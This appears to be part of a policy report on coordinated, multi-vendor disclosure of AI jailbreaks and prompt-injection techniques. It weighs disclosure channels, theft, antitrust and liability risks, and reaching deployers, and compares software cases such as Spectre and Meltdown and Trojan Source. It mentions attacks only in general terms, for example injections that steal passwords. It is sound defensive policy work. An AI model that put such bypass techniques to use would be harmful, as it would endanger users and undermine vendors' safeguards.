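The EU AI Act has rules for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Under such a definition, a researcher's private demonstration of a jailbreak often wouldn't count, even if it worked on eight vendors' systems. Incident reports would therefore arrive too late to prevent the first harm, though they could still help other vendors prevent further harm. FLARE-AI doesn't format its reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report would have to file separately.

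### Theft from a shared store

A database of unfixed techniques would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. But each recipient keeps a copy, and a thief could steal a report from any one of them. Gold Eagle faces the same risk because it collects vulnerabilities in one place. In July, its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

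A central store might add less risk for any one technique than it seems. Suppose ten vendors each receive a report, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it to a thief during the embargo. The chance that at least one loses it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Adding a clearinghouse with the same 1% risk raises the total risk from ten vendors to about 10.5%. If the clearinghouse's risk is 5% because it is a more attractive target, the total is about 14%. In these illustrative figures, sending the technique to ten vendors already accounts for a large part of the risk.

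One theft from a clearinghouse could expose hundreds of techniques at once. FLARE-AI avoids this by keeping no reports, but that means it can't detect when two people have described the same technique to different vendors. As a compromise, a clearinghouse could delete full prompts and harmful outputs once every recipient had confirmed receipt, and keep a short description for comparison. It could also store the most dangerous biology jailbreaks separately and let fewer staff read them.

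### Rivals that withhold or ignore reports

A company that has fixed a jailbreak may prefer not to share it with a rival whose model is still vulnerable, because its own product looks safer by comparison. Longpre and colleagues give competitive incentives as a reason developers may not share findings. This objection applies most strongly to the Forum's agreement, where the companies decide what to share. It applies less to CERT/CC or an independent clearinghouse, because the finder can give the technique to the coordinator before any company can withhold it.

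A coordinator has less power over companies that receive a report and do nothing. Gold Eagle can't order repairs either, and SC Media describes it mainly as a coordination mechanism. Publishing each company's response gives the company some incentive to act, but CERT/CC's note has no statement from six of the seven vendors it contacted. Future notes could list the separate dates on which each vendor acknowledged the report, tested the technique and released a fix, so that an empty field would be more informative than "Unknown".

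### Antitrust and liability

Antitrust law restricts some agreements between competitors, so companies may fear that regular meetings about security could cause them legal problems. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. The risk also depends on what the companies share or agree on. Exchanging a jailbreak so that each can fix its own model is probably easier to defend than agreeing on what to pay researchers. The jointly funded bounty that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would therefore need more care, and it would be safer if the clearinghouse, rather than the companies, set the payments.

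Liability is also a concern because a shared report could become evidence of negligence. A 2015 US law partly protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information with each other and the government. An official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate has not begun to debate its version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

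Even if Congress renews the law, it may not protect the sharing of every jailbreak. The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. A prompt injection that steals passwords seems to fit that description better than a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but that alone might not settle whether the law covers such jailbreaks. Developers would have a clearer reason to share if Congress explicitly protected the sharing of ways around a model's safeguards.

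CERT/CC publishes the dates on which it notified vendors, which makes it harder for a company to deny later that it knew about a problem. The liability risk could encourage companies to respond, but it could also make some less willing to join a voluntary system.

### Deployers and open-weight models

All seven vendors with entries in CERT/CC's note develop their own models. The note has no entries for the many companies that build products on those models, and listing them all would be impractical. Small companies may also lack a VINCE account or the staff to process machine-readable reports. Longpre and colleagues warn that this lack of staff could make FLARE-AI favour larger organisations.

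Model developers are better placed to reach deployers because they know which customers pay for access to their models. A coordinator could give developers early notice if they agree to forward a short warning to those customers. The warning could recommend a protection, such as a confirmation step before an agent sends mail, without describing the technique. If deployers can do nothing about a jailbreak, it may be better to wait until the developer has a fix before warning them.

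Open-weight models are harder to deal with because no one knows who has copies. A coordinator can notify the developer, and FLARE-AI also allows reports to platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face, which helped design the tool. A platform could put a warning on the model's page or offer an updated version, but neither would change copies people had already downloaded.

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model could still add a classifier trained to recognise the technique, if they knew they needed one. A public notice may be the only way to reach everyone in this position, but attackers can read it too. The notice could name the affected models and link to the updated classifier without describing the method. Even this would reveal something, because attackers could test prompts against the classifier to work out what it blocks. The notice would also do nothing about people who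 downloaded the model to misuse it.

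## How shared disclosure has worked for software flaws

None of the channels for reporting AI attack techniques has published enough results to show whether shared disclosure works better than separate reports. Software has a longer record of flaws that affect many vendors at once, and those cases can be compared on five measures: the share of affected vendors told before publication, the time vendors took to fix the flaw, leaks during the embargo, the researcher's workload, and the payment.

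Without a shared process, competing vendors often repeat each other's mistakes. *Déjà Vu* (2020), a study of Mozilla's cryptographic library, gives several examples. In 2011 two researchers described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let an attacker steal a server's secret key by timing its responses. Publication alone did not prompt other vendors to check their own code, and later researchers found the same weakness in many other products, which led to at least seven CVE numbers. Another recurring flaw, which let outsiders redirect a web server's outgoing traffic, led to more than 14.

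### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in the design of modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. This leaves traces in the cache, a small area of fast memory. An attacker can use these traces to work out protected data, such as another customer's passwords on a shared cloud server.

Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a Senate committee that updates could reduce the danger from some variants, but that most would need newly designed processors for a full fix (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Researchers had published three variants in January 2018 and three more by July. In both respects, the flaws are more like prompt injection than like the curl flaw.

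Google's Project Zero reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to chip makers in June 2017. SecurityWeek reported that Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the affected companies and extended its usual 90 days because the repairs were complex. The chip designer Arm told some customers within ten days. Intel reportedly told a group of customers that included Chinese companies before it told the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). No company told CERT/CC, and only IBM said it had contacted the US government before publication (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*).

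The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Information had started to appear publicly in November, and a report on the news site The Register led Google to publish on 3 January, six days early. FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, had received notice only in late December, and its security team couldn't estimate when patches would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. The cloud company DigitalOcean complained that Intel's embargo had limited its ability to understand the impact, while Google, which also sells cloud services, had known about the flaws for about six months.

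Senator John Thune called the late and missing notifications "a big mistake", CyberScoop reported. When current and former officials raised similar concerns earlier, Intel said that it had followed accepted disclosure guidelines and that hackers had not exploited the flaws, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. The lack of known attacks is a reasonable argument for keeping the flaws from the public, but a weak one for not warning those who would have to protect critical systems once the news came out.

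Manion nevertheless considered the process "reasonably successful". Intel, AMD and Arm cooperated although they compete, and large software and service providers protected many users at once. He criticised the companies for putting too much weight on preventing leaks. CERT/CC usually tells more organisations and accepts the greater risk of a leak. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Even 20 leaks in 20,000 cases would be only one in a thousand, though most of those cases probably involved fewer vendors and attracted less attention than this one.

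Several of the updates caused new problems. One for older versions of Windows let any user take complete control of the computer, another stopped some AMD systems from starting, and Intel's update made machines unstable. Manion partly blames the short notice that some vendors received. Short notice can't explain Intel's faulty update, because Intel had known about the flaws since June.

### Dependency confusion

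Most programs rely on packages, pieces of ready-made code that an installer downloads. Companies keep some packages in private stores and take others from public ones. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts how Alex Birsan, a security researcher, noticed that a public PayPal project listed packages that existed only inside PayPal. He wondered what an installer would do if someone put a package with the same name in a public store. Installers often chose the public package if it had a higher version number, and Birsan's code then ran inside the company's network.

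Birsan used the technique on many companies and reported it to each. It worked at more than 35, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. Willison (2021) noted in *10th February 2021* that Birsan earned over $130,000 in bounties, an average of roughly $3,700 per company. The payments were very uneven, though. Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal* gives a maximum of $40,000, so one payment could have been almost a third of the total.

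Separate reports to each company suited dependency confusion because its causes varied. Birsan, quoted in Hasnain's *Dependency Confusion* (2021), lists individual developers' mistakes, misconfigured servers and "systemically vulnerable development pipelines". Organisations had to fix each code repository or build process separately, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*. Each company also learned whether its own network was exposed, which a general warning could not have shown.

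When Birsan published the technique in February 2021, companies he had not tested learned about it at the same time as attackers. Nobody knows how many companies were vulnerable, but the 35 he found were probably a small share, since the technique could affect any company that mixed private and public packages carelessly. The operators of public package stores could reach many of the other vulnerable companies. Packagist, which runs the main package store for the programming language PHP, published advice for all its users (Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*). A shared process would have needed to include these operators early, even though most of the mistakes were in other companies' settings.

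### Trojan Source

A third, better-documented case combined separate reports with a shared embargo. *Trojan Source* describes a technique that hides malicious code with control characters meant for right-to-left languages. The code looks harmless to a human reviewer, but the compiler, the program that turns it into working software, interprets it differently.

Starting on 25 July 2021, the researchers contacted 19 suppliers of compilers, code editors and code-hosting sites, and set a 99-day embargo. On 9 September they reported the technique to CERT/CC, which accepted the case the same day, added three vendors, and gave everyone a private discussion board on VINCE. All 19 suppliers acknowledged the report, but only nine committed to a patch. The Java team thought code editors should deal with the problem. Similarly, GitHub told Tenable that Workspace Trust should deal with the prompt injection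 it had reported.

Even with a shared embargo, the researchers still had to contact vendors through different channels. Seven vendors used an outside platform, six had their own web forms, four took encrypted e-mail and two took only ordinary e-mail. Recipients often closed the report immediately because it did not resemble a familiar flaw. The researchers found that vendors took the report more seriously when it named specific products at risk and had a CERT/CC case.

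Five of the 11 suppliers with bug bounties paid, averaging $2,246.40 each. The total of about $11,200 is less than a tenth of what Birsan earned. Birsan had run code inside each company's network, which is much stronger proof of danger than showing what an attacker might do, so the way each researcher reported doesn't explain the whole difference. But Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), the researchers' own account of the disclosure, warns that the incentives of commercial bounty programmes conflict with those of shared disclosure platforms.

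GitHub searched its public code for the technique and gave the results to the researchers, who found two cases of recipients experimenting with it publicly during the embargo. If these were two of the 22 vendors, about 9% of them risked revealing the technique within three months, or roughly 3% per vendor every 30 days. The earlier embargo model assumed 1%. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not report that any outsider noticed the experiments.

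The CVE Program gave the work two numbers, one for control characters and one for letters that look alike. It assigned both against Unicode, the shared standard for text, rather than against each product. There is no equivalent standard against which to assign a single number to an AI technique that works on models from several developers.

### Guidelines for many vendors

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published guidelines for these cases in June 2017, the same month Google reported Spectre and Meltdown. FIRST wrote in an earlier draft that existing international standards gave only basic guidance, while its own document covered cases more complex than one researcher notifying one vendor. The draft included cases where limited information becomes public before a fix or attackers use a flaw before the vendor knows about it.

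FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) is the updated version. Its six principles, as HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* lists them, are to:

- establish processes and relationships
- communicate clearly and consistently
- build and maintain trust
- minimise exposure
- respond quickly to early disclosure
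- use coordinators "when appropriate".

The last principle leaves a lot of discretion. It would not have required the chip makers to involve CERT/CC, since they could have argued that they already knew whom to contact.

In his testimony, Manion says he would first tell the vendors whose original product has the flaw, then vendors that build on it, and in rare cases major service providers and critical infrastructure operators before publication. If a vendor's policy requires early publication, a coordinator might tell that vendor only shortly before the agreed date. Manion also argues that cases with more participants need shorter embargoes, because participants work at different speeds and a leak becomes more likely.

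He doubts that one global coordinator could handle nearly every such case and suggests a network of coordinators instead. A single AI clearinghouse, as some have proposed, would face the same problem of scale if it had to reach deployers as well as developers.

### Whether publication and deadlines speed up fixes

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws and open-source products faster. Earlier patches don't necessarily reduce harm, because attackers can use a published flaw until the patch arrives.

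Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the group's data for 2001 to 2003 and disputed the common belief that publication speeds up patches. The plot only compares how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws remained unpatched. If the two sets of flaws differed in severity or in the kind of vendor, the plot could hide a real effect of publication. It does show that the result depends on the statistical adjustments.

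A deadline works differently, because the vendor can avoid early publication by finishing in time. Parisa Tabriz of Google reported that vendors fixed 98% of its researchers' reports within 90 days, compared with 25% before Google introduced deadlines (Security Boulevard, 2018). This is a much larger change than one would expect from Arora and colleagues' findings, but it is a comparison over time without a control group, so vendors may have improved for other reasons. Few independent researchers have as much influence as Google.

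Neither publication nor a deadline guarantees a fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of 1,396 reports about Python packages in which maintainers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after publication, with a median delay of two months.

### Whether coordinators help

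Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC handled. They suggest that CERT/CC has better contacts with vendors and that its analysis is useful. But CERT/CC may take on flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway, so the finding doesn't prove that coordination caused the faster response.

The evidence that coordinators reach more vendors is stronger. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews 15 large operations. For KRACK, a 2017 weakness in Wi-Fi security, the finders initially identified at least six vendors, and the number grew to 84 with CERT/CC's help. But contacted vendors don't always release fixes. In a case that involved at least eight suppliers of internet routing software, the review lists five that released fixes, two that did not and one that ended support for its product.

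Chen and van der Ham-de Vos also compared attempts to warn the operators of vulnerable systems, who are in a similar position to AI deployers. When researchers e-mailed operators they didn't know, often only 2% to 30% of the systems were fixed. In one study, 75% of an internet provider's customers fixed the problem after the provider e-mailed them, and 87% fixed it when the provider instead restricted their connections until they acted. The flaws and recipients differed, but the results support letting model developers warn their own customers, who already know them and depend on their service.

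### The cases compared

| Measure | Spectre and Meltdown | Trojan Source | Dependency confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Shared embargo led by vendors | Separate reports under a shared embargo, with CERT/CC joining later | Separate reports, then publication |
| Affected organisations reached before publication | Chip makers and large software companies early, FreeBSD late; share unknown | 22 vendors; share unknown | More than 35 companies; probably a small share |
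| Time to fix | About six months to publication, with faulty updates afterwards | Nine of the original 19 suppliers committed to a patch; embargo of 99 days | No overall figures |
| Leaks | Early hints in November, then publication six days early | Two public experiments by recipients | None documented in these accounts |
| Work for the researcher | Vendors did much of the coordination | Several reporting systems, with help from CERT/CC | A separate test and report for each company |
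| Payment | No figures | About $11,200 | Over $130,000 |

Three cases are too few to establish which model is better, especially since their flaws were so different. KRACK gives the clearest reason to expect a shared process to reach more vendors. Separate reporting paid better and gave each company proof about its own systems. Repair times can't be compared fairly because nobody published them for the companies that Birsan tested.

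### What carries over to AI techniques

Software disclosure is the best model for AI when products share a root cause. Intel, AMD and Arm could cooperate because their processors had a similar weakness, even though their designs differed. AI developers could likewise share examples of a technique and an explanation of how it works, while each repairs its own model. New variants of Spectre appeared after the first fixes, which suggests that such a group should keep working together after publication.

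Manion's order of notification also fits AI, because model developers correspond to chip makers, and deployers to the companies that build on their chips. Faulty updates are a risk for AI too, since a hurried classifier update could block many harmless requests.

The idea of a definite patch applies less well to AI attack techniques. A compiler can reject the control characters used in Trojan Source every time, so its supplier knows exactly when the fix is complete. Even with that clear end point, fewer than half of the original recipients of the Trojan Source disclosure committed to a patch. For an AI technique, the end point would have to be an agreed success rate for the attack.

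The number of vendors to notify depends on where the fix belongs. If it belongs in the model, a coordinator could reach the developers as easily as Google reached three chip makers, because the widely used AI agents mostly rely on three model families. If each agent's permissions need changing, the case looks more like dependency confusion, because many companies must check their own settings. Neither process would reach open-weight models that have already been downloaded.

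The six-month embargo is a poor model for most jailbreaks, because specialists can find new ones within hours. Spectre and Meltdown took advanced research to find, and hints still reached the public after about five months. However, hosted AI models avoid one of software's longest delays, the wait for users to install patches. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that the average time from reserving a CVE number to publication had fallen to about 33 days in 2024, but the median time to remedy a critical flaw was 1,668 days. The study attributes much of this to slow development and installation of patches. An AI developer can install a fix for all users of a hosted model at once, so faster reporting could help more there than it did for software.

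Payment depends more on the vendors' choices than on the technology. A researcher with a prompt injection that works across products could follow Birsan's example, demonstrate the harm in each product and collect several bounties. The researcher could lose some of those bounties by telling every vendor at once through a coordinator.
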